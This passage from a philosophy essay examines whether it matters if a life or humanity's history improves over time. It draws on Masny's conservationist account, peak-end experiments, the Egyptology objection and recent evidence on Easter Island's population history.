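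A simpler explanation is that good lives that start at their peak are hard to imagine. Babies can't write novels or have happy marriages, so a reader who tries to picture a childhood as good as the best middle age may picture something less good. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* tries to correct for this with Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. A normal Button has 2 units of well-being in infancy, then 5, 10, 15 and 20 in later stages. A backwards Button lives through the same stages in reverse, so both lives total 52.

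The paper then explains why we would still rather be the normal Button. At any point in life, we want good things to be ahead of us and bad things to be behind us. After three stages, the normal Button has had 17 units and has 35 to come, while the backwards Button has had 45 and has only 7 to come. Anyone who compares their prospects at that point will rightly prefer to be the normal one. But the normal Button is better off only if we ignore what each has already had, since both get 52 units over their whole lives.

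This is the best explanation of the preference available to a defender of the additive view, because most people do care more about their future than their past, and this need not involve any confusion. It explains why people prefer rising lives when they imagine themselves partway through one. It works less well for people who compare two completed lives, neither their own, and still think the rising one went better.

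Another of the paper's arguments is less successful. A genie offers to replace five years of past suffering with five happy years, and the paper argues that it would be silly to refuse on the grounds that the change would flatten the slope of one's life. Anyone who gives the slope modest weight can agree. On the formula above, changing five years in the middle of a life doesn't affect the bonus at all.

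### Experiments on sequences and endings

Psychologists and economists have studied the preference for improvement since the early 1990s, mostly with things much smaller than whole lives. *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?* (Loewenstein and Sicherman 1991) reported that many survey respondents preferred rising wages even when the rising sequence was worth less after accounting for interest. Economists had assumed that workers would rather have their highest pay first, because they could save it and earn interest.

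Loewenstein and Sicherman tested three explanations of the preference for rising wages. Wages might be special because people associate them with productivity. People might get satisfaction from increases in what they consume as well as from the amount. Or they might be making a mistake, and would choose differently if somebody explained the case for falling wages. The preference was stronger for wages than for money from other sources, which suggests that part of it depends on what a raise means to people. That fits Dorsey's idea that an upward slope is a sign of something else that is valuable. Wages also aren't the same as well-being, since someone whose wages fall can save in the early years and still live better each year than the last.

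George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about dinners, and 86 per cent preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of those who preferred the French restaurant, 80 per cent would rather have the French dinner in one month than in two. But when they were to have both dinners, a month apart, 57 per cent wanted the Greek one first, saving the better dinner for last. That majority was small, though, and an additive theorist would count the pleasure of looking forward to a good meal.

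The best-known experiment is by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993). Thirty-two male students each held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still painful. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

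Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi found something similar for whole lives in three studies, reported in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001). Participants read about a woman called Jen who had a wonderful life and died suddenly and painlessly. In some versions, she lived for five more years that were pleasant but less so than before. People rated her life as better without the extra years. The psychologists called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at twenty-four. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it continued for some years that were bad but less bad, which the psychologists called the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect. Participants paid very little attention to how long the lives were.

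Later research supports the general finding for short experiences. In a randomised trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, published in 2003, half had the instrument left in place for a few extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients remembered the procedure as about 10 per cent less unpleasant. A meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues (2022) found that the most intense moment and the end of an experience together predict how people rate it afterwards, while its duration predicts almost nothing. But the average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well, and the trend over time predicted them less well. Studies of holidays and meals have found little or no special effect of peaks and endings. People who prefer rising payments also don't seem especially likely to prefer improvement in other things, so these results may not all come from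 a single taste for improvement.

The experiments show that the preference is common and that it can lead people to choose more pain, which should make us less confident when we appeal to it. But some of the experiments are more relevant to the philosophical question than others. The students who put their hands in cold water were relying on memory, and some of them might have chosen differently if they had seen a graph of their pain. A philosopher comparing two lives already knows how each one goes over time. The people who read about Jen were in much the same position as Velleman's readers, so their judgments are more troubling.

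Their judgments are also too strong for most theories that might vindicate them. Suppose Jen's life has three periods at 8, and the extra years add a fourth at 5. The longer life totals 29 and the shorter one 24. On the formula above, the longer life loses 3*b* for its decline, so the shorter life is better only if *b* is more than 5/3. But a defender of the pattern account can't let *b* exceed 1 without recommending worse childhoods. If the last period counts double, as it might on a simple version of Fletcher's view, the longer life is still better, by 34 to 32. Few people who rate Jen's shorter life more highly would turn down the extra five years if they were Jen.

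If readers pay so little attention to the length of a life, they probably don't pay much attention when a philosopher tells them that two totals are equal. This supports the sceptics' suspicion that people who prefer the rising life aren't imagining lives with equal well-being. It doesn't show that the preference is wrong, since a crude habit of judgment can give the right answer. The belief that five more pleasant years make a life better is also an intuition.

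These results are much weaker evidence against the relational view. Velleman's politician wins the election in one life and the lottery in the other, but both lives have the same slope, the same length and an equally happy ending. A bias towards good endings therefore can't explain why anybody prefers the life in which he wins the election.

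## Whether what holds for a life holds for humanity's history

People often talk about humanity as if it were one person. In a passage Masny quotes, Toby Ord compares the million years a typical mammal species survives to a life of eighty years. On that scale humanity is sixteen, "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". If the comparison is good, whatever makes it better for a person's life to improve over time might also make it better for history to do so.

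Masny calls his two histories Improvement and Decline. Improvement begins with hardship, passes through mixed fortune and ends in flourishing. Decline has the same periods in reverse order, just as Fall reverses Rise. Many people nevertheless prefer Improvement. For individual lives, an additive theorist could explain such a preference by our wish to have good things ahead of us and bad things behind us. That explanation works less well here, because people also prefer improvement for civilisations that aren't their own, including ones that might have died out long ago on other planets.

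The philosopher Franz Brentano endorsed the general principle that improvement is good, and called this good *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress. Masny thinks the principle is too general. He argues that the temporal location, pattern and narrative accounts all fail when extended from lives to histories.

### Generations that never meet

The philosopher Johann Frick imagines humans who live like mayflies. Each generation lays eggs and vanishes without trace before the next one hatches, so nobody can help, harm or teach anyone born later. Frick was asking why we should want humanity to survive, but Masny uses the case to test whether order matters. In one version, storms and earthquakes become rarer over time, so each generation lives better than the last. In the other, they become more frequent and people's lives get worse. The improving version is better on the temporal location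 account, because its good periods come later, and on the pattern account, because lives improve over time. Masny thinks the two versions are equally good.

A defender of the pattern account could agree with him. When a miserable man dies the day before strangers have a happy child, nobody thinks the two lives form an upward curve that is good in itself. Kamm's account applies within one person's life, and a version for histories could apply only within one connected society. Masny considers restricting the account to generations that affect each other, but calls this ad hoc because Kamm requires no such link within a life, as her example of a lottery win after a bad marriage shows. But in that example, the same person has the bad marriage and wins the lottery. Generations are made up of different people, so something else has to make them parts of one history, and their effects on each other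 are an obvious candidate, which makes the restriction less arbitrary than he suggests.

It doesn't help with his second case, though. Here the generations are closely connected, and their traditions, languages, art and science stay much the same. Only the taste of food changes. In one history, fruit and vegetables start bland and slowly become delicious, and in the other they go from delicious to bland. Masny thinks these two histories are equally good as well.

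The case resembles Dorsey's two wine drinkers, and one could again reply that the value of such a small improvement is too slight to notice. Masny anticipates this reply, saying that food matters a great deal in most people's lives, so the difference in pleasure could be very large. But bland vegetables are a poor way to picture a large difference. A better example would be a history in which everyone in the first generations has a severe, constant toothache, which weakens over the centuries until the last generations feel no pain. Some people who were indifferent about the vegetables will prefer this history to its reverse, although the two again differ only in how people feel. If they are right, Masny's case shows that the order of mild pleasures doesn't matter, but leaves open whether the order of serious suffering does.

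Masny concludes that Improvement is typically, but not always, better than Decline. He compares this to the badness of death. We may at first think that death is always bad for the person who dies, and then notice that it isn't when only great pain lies ahead. We still need to explain why death is bad in the cases where it is.

### Equality found and lost

The mayflies and the vegetables are not a problem for the narrative account, because the two histories in each pair don't differ in how far people learn from earlier generations' mistakes or make a success of their efforts. Masny argues that the account fails elsewhere because it misses cases where order does matter.

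In a history that Masny calls Found Equality, people are very unequal at first. Each generation is a little more equal than the last, but only because people happen to discover new resources that mainly benefit the worst-off. In Lost Equality, people start out equal, then neglect their equal relations until these break down. The changes may be so slow that nobody notices them. The two histories contain equal amounts of learning from mistakes and rewarded effort, yet Masny thinks Found Equality is better.

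He is probably right, but the two histories differ in more than order. Equality arrives by luck in Found Equality and disappears through neglect in Lost Equality, so anyone who objects to neglect has a separate reason to prefer Found Equality. If we change Lost Equality so that a blight slowly ruins the crops on which the poorest people depend, luck explains both changes, and the preference becomes much weaker. Masny himself holds that order makes no difference when luck accounts for everything. He explains the preference for Improvement by saying that people in declining histories tend to fail to preserve valuable things, which is why the neglect matters to him.

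A narrative theorist could add neglect to the list of relations that count. Stories about heirs who squander a fortune are at least as familiar as stories about people who earn one. Masny replies that nothing would then unify the list. He already finds it unclear what learning from a mistake has in common with succeeding after a struggle, or why these relations matter when others don't. For example, a delicious kale salad at lunch doesn't cancel the pain of a toe he stubbed the day before. Kauppinen's version is more unified because it makes everything depend on merited success in valuable goals, but it misses Found Equality, where nobody needs to have been pursuing equality. So the narrative theorist has to choose between a unified account and one that covers this case.

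This dilemma is less serious than it looks, because many good theories of value lack unity, even though that is a drawback. Masny's own list of what makes a period go well ranges from well-being to biodiversity, and he doesn't say what the items have in common.

Masny's better objection concerns past oppression. Velleman thinks a lesson can redeem a misfortune in the life of the person who suffered it. People today have learned a great deal from centuries of racial and gender discrimination, for example about how education can challenge stereotypes and what collective action can achieve. Masny finds it implausible that these lessons cancel the badness of what the victims went through.

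Velleman thinks later success makes a life better as a whole without making its bad years any better to have lived through. A narrative theorist could make the smaller claim that the lessons likewise make history better as a whole, while the suffering remains exactly as bad as it was. But when Ding learns from his failed marriage, his own life improves. The victims of discrimination died before anyone learned these lessons, and the lessons don't make their lives any better.

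### Nobody to compensate

The objection from past oppression points to a more general difference between a life and a history. As Masny reports, O'Brien (2021) observes in *Conservatism Reconsidered* that a history, unlike a life, has no clear subject, which makes it hard to see why its narrative structure would have any value.

Within one life, later benefits can make up for earlier harms, as when an unpleasant visit to the dentist spares the same person worse pain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* uses this example of a trade-off that nearly everyone accepts, and adds that utilitarians go further by making such trade-offs between people. If Rise is one person's life, the child at level 2 grows up to be the adult at level 8, but if it is a history, the people of period 1 live at level 2 and die without reaching 8.

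Kant's builders, who work on a building that only the last generation will live in, are in the same position. Their work may be necessary for the species to develop, as Kant thought, but that doesn't give them anything in return. Their heirs can't compensate them, however grateful they are, because the builders are dead by the time the heirs have anything to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* reports that some Enlightenment thinkers believed world history has an end of its own, which can be seen in progress towards freedom. If so, the builders served a purpose, but that doesn't compensate them either.

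In Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov supposes that history is leading to a final harmony in which everyone will understand what the suffering was for, but he refuses to accept it. He says he hasn't suffered in order to fertilise the soil for somebody else's happiness, and the suffering of children troubles him even more. He asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to torture one small child if that would make everyone happy in the end, and Alyosha says no.

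Part of Ivan's complaint is that a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another. But he also thinks that nothing could make up for some suffering, even for the person who suffered. He says a mother has no right to forgive the man who tortured her child, even if the child forgives him, and he would refuse the harmony even if the victims were there to enjoy it. One can doubt this second claim and still accept the first.

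These complaints are at least as troubling for the additive view, since on that view a gain in period 4 makes up for an equal loss in period 1, no matter who gains and who loses. An additive theorist therefore can't use them against the pattern account. Also, nobody needs compensation in Masny's original comparison, because the same people could live in Improvement and Decline and be equally well off in both.

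It wouldn't benefit anybody either, however, and this becomes a serious problem when a better shape requires making some people worse off. With a large enough bonus for improvement, Rise ranks above High, although its early generations are much poorer and its last generation is no richer. A woman who had a worse childhood for the sake of a better-shaped life would at least have that life herself. In Rise, people go without so that the history can improve over time, and no one is better off for it. Masny compares this to making people equal by harming whoever is better off. He finds it highly counterintuitive that an improvement achieved this way could be valuable.

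### Better without being better for anyone

The best reply to O'Brien is that something can be good without being good for anyone. Many people think it is bad when a species of beetle dies out, even if no person misses it and no single beetle is worse off as a result. Perhaps an improving history is valuable in the same impersonal way. Masny's question is about impersonal value, so the lack of a subject doesn't settle it.

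But this reply gives up most of the support that the comparison with lives was meant to provide. Velleman explained the value of a life's shape by a person's interest in her life as a whole, an interest he thought a cow couldn't have. If nobody stands to history as a person stands to her life, his explanation doesn't carry over. Some philosophers might answer that humanity can have something like a life of its own if later generations continue a shared project. Whether history's shape matters would then depend on how closely the generations are connected, and improvement alone wouldn't be enough.

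The value of a long history has to be largely impersonal for another reason. Kahane applies the nonidentity problem to history in general in *History and Persons*. If something had prevented the Black Death, different couples would have met and almost nobody who was born after 1353 would have existed, including the soldiers who died in the First World War. That history could have been far better than ours, but it wouldn't have been better for those soldiers, because they would never have existed.

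So the same people could live in both Improvement and Decline only in a thought experiment. In any realistic case, a history that took a different course would soon contain different people. This makes Kant's puzzle worse. If the early generations had stopped building, different people would have lived in the poorer building that resulted. The builders worked for whoever would come later, but their work did not make the people who came better off than they would otherwise have been.

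Kahane doesn't think we should judge the past only in impersonal terms. He compares three possibilities. In the first, which is what actually happened, some people lived terrible lives, at a welfare level of 1. In the second, the same people lived at 7. In the third, history went differently at an earlier point, so that other people lived in their place at 12. The third is impersonally best, but Kahane prefers the second. He says that removing evil by erasing its victims is "like using a guillotine to stop a headache". When we mourn the victims of an atrocity, we wish that they had lived better lives, and it would be no comfort to learn that happier strangers could have replaced them.

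This seems right about mourning, and it suggests that the direction of history matters less to us than what happened to the people in it. Kahane still gives impersonal value some weight. Suppose a small change in the Middle Ages would have made a few people then slightly better off, but led to centuries of misery for people who, as things turned out, never existed. On a purely person-centred view we ought to wish for that change, but he thinks we shouldn't. His example shows that we care about the lives of people who might have existed, but it gives no reason to think that the order of those lives also matters.

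### Why the ancients might matter to a choice made now

Even if the shape of history has impersonal value, counting that value may have strange implications for people's choices. Philosophers first noticed this kind of problem in the average view, on which the best population is the one with the highest average well-being. McMahan, in *Problems of Population Theory*, considers a version that averages over everyone who ever lives. On that version, whether a couple ought to have a child depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were.

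Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, applied the average view to ancient Egypt. If the Egyptians lived very well, a child born today is more likely to lower the average and so make things worse. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". He also argued that if people will live extremely well for many centuries, the average view counts against having a child now, even if the child's life would be good and would affect none of those people.

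This is called the Egyptology objection. It relies on separability, the condition that the ranking of two options does not depend on periods or people that are the same in both. The additive view meets this condition because the Egyptians add the same amount to each option's total.

On some order-sensitive views, the best choice now can depend on how well people lived in the distant past. Suppose a history's value is the sum of its periods' scores, plus three points if no period is worse than the one before it. People now alive can choose either steady growth, with scores of 5 and 7 in periods 3 and 4, or a boom, with scores of 9 and 5. Period 2 scored 4, but historians disagree about whether period 1 scored 2 or 6. If it scored 2, steady growth earns the extra points and is better overall. If it scored 6, neither option can earn them, and the boom is better.

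| Score of the ancients | Steady growth | Boom | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 + 4 + 5 + 7 + 3 = 21 | 2 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 20 | Steady growth |
| 6 | 6 + 4 + 5 + 7 = 22 | 6 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 24 | Boom |

If the ancients were poor, steady growth would complete an unbroken rise, and the bonus for that makes up for its lower total. If they were rich, history has already declined once and the bonus is no longer available, so the boom is better. A finance minister choosing between the two would therefore need evidence from Egyptology, even though her choice does not affect the ancients and their wealth makes no difference to anyone alive now. She might also need evidence from astronomy, because an unavoidable disaster in a fifth period would rule out the bonus and so favour the boom.

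The objection doesn't apply to every view on which order matters. On the temporal location account with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, steady growth adds 15 + 28 = 43 points and the boom adds 27 + 20 = 47, so the boom is better however the ancients lived. The simplest pattern account also ranks the options the same way on both estimates, because its bonus depends only on the first and last periods, and the first is the same whichever option people choose. If *b* is again the bonus for each point gained, the boom is better by 2 − 2*b*, which is positive when *b* is below 1. The objection does apply to views that give a bonus for unbroken progress or count a loss for more than an equal gain. Those are more natural ways to value improvement than a fixed set of weights, so the objection still affects many people who think that patterns matter.

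Someone can reject the additive view without violating separability. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, report that full separability leads to a family of additive views only in combination with several other assumptions. One is that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being (anonymity). If the scores measure well-being, Rise and Fall have equal numbers of people at each level, so anonymity alone implies that they are equally good. Anyone who prefers Rise must then reject anonymity, but can keep separability, as the temporal location account does.

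Tarsney and colleagues also deny that all violations of separability are equally absurd. Some egalitarians object to inequality only between people who stand in certain relationships, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. These egalitarians might think it wrong to create a child whose life would be barely good and much worse than her neighbours' lives. That view is disputable, but a child's neighbours are at least relevant to her life. People aren't relevant to her life just because they live at the same time. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica had no more reason than we have to consider the Egyptians' standard of living before having a baby, because she could never have met or even heard of them.

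By this standard, the bonus for unbroken progress does badly. It makes the ancients' well-being relevant whether or not they have any connection to us, and it would apply even among the mayflies. A relational view does much better. If archaeologists discover that the ancients dug half of a canal, this might be a reason to dig the other half. Courts often rely on historical research to decide whether somebody's ancestors stole a piece of land, and nobody finds this absurd. In these cases the past matters because what people did bears on the present choice, and their average well-being is irrelevant.

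A relational theorist still has to say how far back such connections reach. Tarsney and colleagues point out that morally significant relationships needn't carry over along a chain. Each generation since the ancient Egyptians may owe something to the one before it, even if no one alive today has a significant relationship with an ancient Egyptian. If so, human history may be more like a series of overlapping lives than one long life, and it isn't obvious that the whole series has a shape that matters.

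A defender of the bonus could respond that violations of separability are common. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) presents a theory on which variety is valuable, so each new experience adds less if many similar ones already exist. Forethought accepts that on this theory too, the value of a life today can depend on the distant past, but argues that almost every alternative to adding up well-being has the same problem, in most cases to a worse degree. That is a reasonable defence of a theory whose violations are limited. On the saturation view, the Egyptians affect the value of our experiences only if theirs were similar, and it makes some sense that a repeated experience should add less, whereas the bonus does not depend on any similarity between their experiences and ours.

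Another possible defence is that the shape of history matters to what we should hope for or regret, but not to what we should do. There is clearly room for such attitudes. Kahane, in *The Significance of the Past*, imagines benevolent aliens who offer to solve our most pressing problems if we close our museums and history departments and send our archives to the landfill. He thinks accepting would be a profound mistake, because the people of the past and what happened to them deserve our attention even when knowing about them is of no use. Someone can agree with him and still see no connection between the Egyptians and economic policy. But the two questions are hard to separate when the choice itself will determine the shape. If steady growth would make the whole history better, it would be odd to say the minister has no reason to choose it.

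The same dependence on the past is much easier to accept within a life. Suppose a woman of sixty can choose between ten years of steady work and one brilliant year followed by a decline. The second option would give her slightly more well-being in total. She might still want to know whether her life has improved steadily up to now, and choose the steady work if it has. An additive theorist would think she was making a mistake, but nobody would tell her that her childhood is as irrelevant to her choice as ancient Egypt is.

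## Loss of valuable things as the explanation

The woman of sixty can care about her life as a whole, but nobody has that relation to human history. Masny therefore proposes that a history can be worse, without being worse for anyone, when people lose languages, artworks, traditions, shared projects and relations of equality that they could have passed on. On his conservationist account, Improvement is better than Decline if and only if people conserve such things better in Improvement. People usually conserve less in declining histories, so Improvement is usually better.

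The account combines a claim about what people have reason to do with a claim about what makes a history bad.

### A reason to keep what exists

Masny thinks people have a moral reason to preserve the Golden Gate Bridge even if engineers could replace it with a finer one. Nobody has such a reason to preserve a $10 bill when another could replace it. Philosophers call this view conservatism about value. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends it as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when the replacement would have greater value. Cohen distinguishes valuing something as the particular thing it is from valuing it because of its relation to oneself, as people value a grandmother's ring. Masny needs the first kind, because he thinks everyone has a reason to protect the bridge, including people who have never seen it. The reason is pro tanto, so a vastly better replacement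 can outweigh it.

Cohen argues that anyone who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as a mere container for beauty. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we should care about the statue and not just the amount of value in it, but doubts that this is enough. If you lost one of Princess Diana's dresses but acquired another that was just as valuable, you could value both for their own sake and still have little to regret. Cohen's principle also seems to cover too much, since nobody has a reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available.

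The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people's reason to preserve a valuable thing depends on their valuing it themselves. Nebel objects that a great work of art would deserve protection even if nobody appreciated it. He argues instead that we have reason to preserve things that are worth caring about for their own sake, when and because survival is good for them. For example, bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem, and ending a friendship is bad for the friendship.

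Masny leaves the choice between these versions open because each could support his account, but they don't support it equally well. In Lost Equality, people might let equality crumble because they have gradually stopped caring about it, as often happens. On Scheffler's version, people who no longer value equality have no conservative reason to maintain it, so they don't fail at anything by letting it go. Anyone using Nebel's version would have to explain what it means for a relation between millions of people to fare well or badly. Masny's best case against the narrative account therefore fits most easily with something like Cohen's version, which has the most trouble explaining why sandcastles don't qualify. Masny answers that we must ask whether preserving a thing would be a fitting response to its value and nature. That gives the right result for a firework display, but it is closer to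 describing the problem than solving it.

Others doubt that a special reason to conserve is needed. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. A new bridge would lack the old one's history, so it might not be the better bridge. *Conservatism Reconsidered* also finds that Cohen's own cases don't favour his view over standard ones, but offers another case that does. A woman wakes up without her memory. Either a valuable object existed in the past and is now gone, or the same object exists now and will last just as long. If only the amount of value in each history matters, the two are equally good, but someone with Cohen's attitude need not see them that way.

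### From a reason to a bad event

Even if there is a reason to keep the bridge, it doesn't follow that a history without it is worse. To support that further claim, Masny starts from the view, discussed by Temkin and Parfit, that it is bad in itself when people deceive each other, act unjustly or break promises, even if nothing bad follows. He thinks the same is true when people destroy or neglect certain valuable parts of their culture. He calls this the Bad Acts Thesis. He doesn't defend it separately, but argues that it and conservatism about value together best explain our judgments about histories.

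His extension is less secure than the view he extends. A broken promise has a victim, and much of its badness seems to come from what the promise-breaker owed that person, whereas nobody owes anything to a bridge. This difference will not trouble someone who thinks the extinction of a beetle species is bad without being bad for anyone, but it may trouble others.

The thesis also applies only when the disappearance of a valuable thing is linked in the right way to someone's actions or attitudes. If lightning burns down a library, for example, that is not a failure of conservation, unless perhaps the trustees had refused to pay for a lightning rod.

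Although failing to conserve something is bad in itself, Masny denies that succeeding is good in itself. If it were, people would have a reason to create valuable things just to look after them later. He compares this to making a promise for the sake of keeping it.

Because of this asymmetry, people who never create anything valuable, like Frick's mayflies, have no losses counted against them. This is usually no problem for the theory, because a library also does good while it stands, and Masny counts that good separately. But he suggests that the badness of losing something is proportional to its value, so whether a library was worth building can depend on the proportion. Suppose a library adds 10 points to a history before its owners let it rot. It was still worth building if the neglect takes away 5 points, but not if it takes away 12. A conservationist therefore has to limit the penalty,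 much as a defender of the pattern account has to keep *b* below 1. Even a limited penalty could count against building a magnificent library that careless heirs would ruin within a year.

### Revolutions and plateaus

The Industrial Revolution ended many old ways of life, but few people wish it had never happened. Masny replies that much of what it ended, such as feudalism and widespread illiteracy, was not worth keeping. Where it did destroy valuable things, the gains may have outweighed the loss. He cites estimates that about 84 per cent of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with less than 10 per cent today. He also thinks that our attitude to the Industrial Revolution is divided, and that his account explains why.

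This is a good reply, although one of his examples of a regrettable loss is the destruction of the natural environment, and the natural environment isn't part of anyone's culture. Either the account has to cover forests as well as languages, or regret about forests needs another explanation. Mixed feelings are also weak evidence for the account, since anyone who values several things will have them when some get better and others get worse. The distinctively conservative feeling is regret for a thing that was replaced by something better of the same kind.

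Another challenge comes from comparing Improvement with Plateau, a history in which humanity's fortunes start mixed and stay mixed. Plateau might be written as 5, 5, 5, 5, which has the same total as Rise. Nobody in it seems to lose anything, so it is hard to see how a theory of loss could rank it below Improvement. The philosopher Knutzen had already rejected conservatism as an explanation of why progress matters, arguing that it gives no value to cultural change as such and is compatible with endless stasis.

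Masny answers that the Grand Canyon can be conserved by leaving it as it is, but a practice such as art continues only if people make new art. Likewise, the campaign against malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year, continues only if researchers look for better treatments and health workers extend prevention. Such efforts usually lead to improvement, so if nothing gets better over many generations, people have probably let some valuable practice or project decline.

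But people may work just as hard on malaria in Plateau and have no luck. Masny accepts that Improvement isn't better than Plateau in every case, so he can say the two are equally good here. His reply may also prove too much. High stays at 8 throughout, and few people will suspect its inhabitants of neglect. He could say a society at 8 has less left to improve, but then a flat line is evidence of neglect only at some levels.

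### What happened on Easter Island

Some declines seem tragic even though nobody is to blame. Masny discusses Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, where isolation and scarce resources might have doomed any society. Drawing on Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*, he says that settlers arrived around 800 and that their civilisation peaked around 1200, then declined until at least the eighteenth century. He attributes the decline largely to the islanders, who used up timber and labour on nearly 1,000 stone statues as tribes competed for status. On this reading, the collapse was a failure of conservation, so his account can explain why it was bad.

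The evidence now points to a different history. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived before the disasters of the 1860s. They inferred that the population was smallest around the time of settlement, which they put at about 1250, and then grew steadily. Simulations in which at least half the population disappeared in the 1600s didn't match the genetic data, and those with no crash fitted best. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* tested four hypotheses about the island's population against radiocarbon dates. The results didn't show which was right, but none of the fitted models showed a collapse before Europeans came. In the University of Arizona's *Study challenges popular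 idea that Easter Islanders committed 'ecocide'*, Dylan Davis, who led a survey of the island's rock gardens, says the population could never have been as large as some earlier estimates.

The statues may also have taken less work than Masny assumes. Lipo, Hunt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Megalithic statue (moai) production on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)* that crews of 15 to 50 people could have "walked" even the largest ones upright to their platforms. They found 30 separate work areas in the main quarry, which suggests that small clans carved statues independently. This is consistent with the competition Masny describes, but not with the ruin. Still, the islanders and the rats they brought did strip the island of its trees, and the genetic study can't show how much ecological damage this did.

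The catastrophe came later. Marshall's *What really happened on Easter Island?* recounts that Dutch sailors killed 10 to 12 islanders in 1722, on the first recorded visit by Europeans. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population, and after a smallpox outbreak only about 110 people remained.

Masny can still say that agents destroyed a valuable culture, since the raiders were agents, but the correction makes his emphasis on agency less convincing. Readers who thought the islanders had ruined themselves will change their minds about whom to blame when they learn that raiders and smallpox did it. They are unlikely to find the loss of the culture any less bad, and they would probably feel the same if smallpox alone had caused it. For readers who think decline is worse even when luck explains everything, Masny offers a weaker thesis, that failures of conservation are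 only one of the things that make declining histories worse.

### When change is continuation

Life on Rapa Nui changed a great deal between settlement and the slave raids. Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025) describes a drought that began around 1550 and cut annual rainfall by roughly 600 to 800 millimetres. Around the same time, islanders seem to have built fewer statue platforms. They also developed a new order in which men could win power through athletic competition instead of inheriting it from the ancestors the statues represented. The dates are disputed, because Robert DiNapoli's team found that platform building continued until Europeans arrived, a result Scientific American reported as controversial.

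Whether the islanders lost a tradition or continued one depends on how we describe it. If the tradition was carving statues, it eventually ended, but if it was a way of choosing and honouring leaders, it continued in a new form. This is a problem for the conservationist account, because a loss counts against a history and a successful adaptation doesn't.

Scheffler (2009), in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, holds that people legitimately preserve a culture by creatively extending the practices they inherit. In a passage Masny quotes, he writes that "survival is successful change". Cultures absorb influences, modify some practices and drop others, and if people somehow stopped a culture from changing, it would be dead. Masny doubts that a whole culture is the right thing to conserve, but thinks that particular practices, such as making art, also survive by changing.

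Scheffler's remark suggests asking who makes a change and whether they are still working with what they inherited. The islanders who altered their own institutions during a drought were continuing what they had inherited. The raiders who carried off a third of them had no part in continuing it, and they left the remaining islanders with fewer people to continue it with. Similarly, a language survives gradual changes by its speakers but may not survive a government ban on its use in schools.

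This test works for the clearest cases, but it is much less useful for neglect. In the version of Fall where parents stop paying for schools, nobody forces them to, and they might say they are modifying how they bring up children. To call this a loss, we have to judge that the schools were worth keeping and that nothing the parents do instead carries on what was good about them. The account would be circular if we counted a change as continuation whenever life got better and as loss whenever it got worse, because it would then only restate the preference for improvement. Masny avoids this with the Industrial Revolution, since he thinks the standardisation of languages was a loss even though life got better overall. He also needs a judgment about Plateau that doesn't depend on whether life improves, because the lack of improvement is his main evidence there that people have failed to conserve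 something.

### A decline in which everyone is better off

Masny also considers a history he calls Decline+. It has the same people as Improvement, living at different dates, and each of them has more well-being. If the scores measure only well-being, Improvement might be 2, 4, 6, 8 and Decline+ might be 9, 7, 5, 3, so that everybody gains a point and the total rises from 20 to 24. If people in Decline+ also let a great deal of their culture disappear, and these losses count for more than 4 points, Decline+ is the worse history. That may seem absurd, since nobody in Decline+ would want to swap their life for the one they have in Improvement.

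Masny replies that it seems absurd only if well-being is all that matters. Anyone who also values knowledge or equality has to accept that one history can be better than another even though everyone in it is worse off. He admits that he has no general method for weighing conservation against well-being.

He then distinguishes this challenge from the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism. The objection is that if equality of well-being is good in itself, a storm that ruins the rich and helps nobody makes things better in one way. Masny is troubled that merely making some people worse off is enough to produce the supposed good, and he made the same complaint about the pattern account. He argues that his own account avoids this problem because making people miserable doesn't save any languages or paintings.

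That is correct for languages and paintings, but he also lists relations of equality among the things to conserve. Suppose everyone is at 5, and a discovery would raise half of them to 8 and leave the rest where they are. People could conserve equality by throwing the discovery away, which would deprive half of them of the gain and benefit no one. If the equality worth conserving is equality of well-being, the levelling-down objection applies to his account too. He could say that he means equal standing or power, which doesn't have to vary with well-being. However, people in Found Equality become equal because new resources mainly benefit the worst-off, which looks much more like a change in well-being than in standing or power.

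### Compound X

Masny ends with a practical case in which people discover Compound X, a resource that can greatly raise living standards everywhere but will eventually run out and has no substitute. They could use most of it now, reach a peak quickly and then stagnate, or they could save most of it, phase it in gradually and aim for steady improvement until the end of human history. If the shape of history didn't matter, he says, either plan would be fine, other things being equal. His account favours the second, because the first would leave later generations unable to maintain what earlier ones had built.

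He thinks fossil fuels, fertile soil, fresh water and a moderate climate may together be our Compound X. We should leave our descendants enough of them to sustain and develop the valuable parts of our culture, which is a much higher standard than leaving enough for lives worth living.

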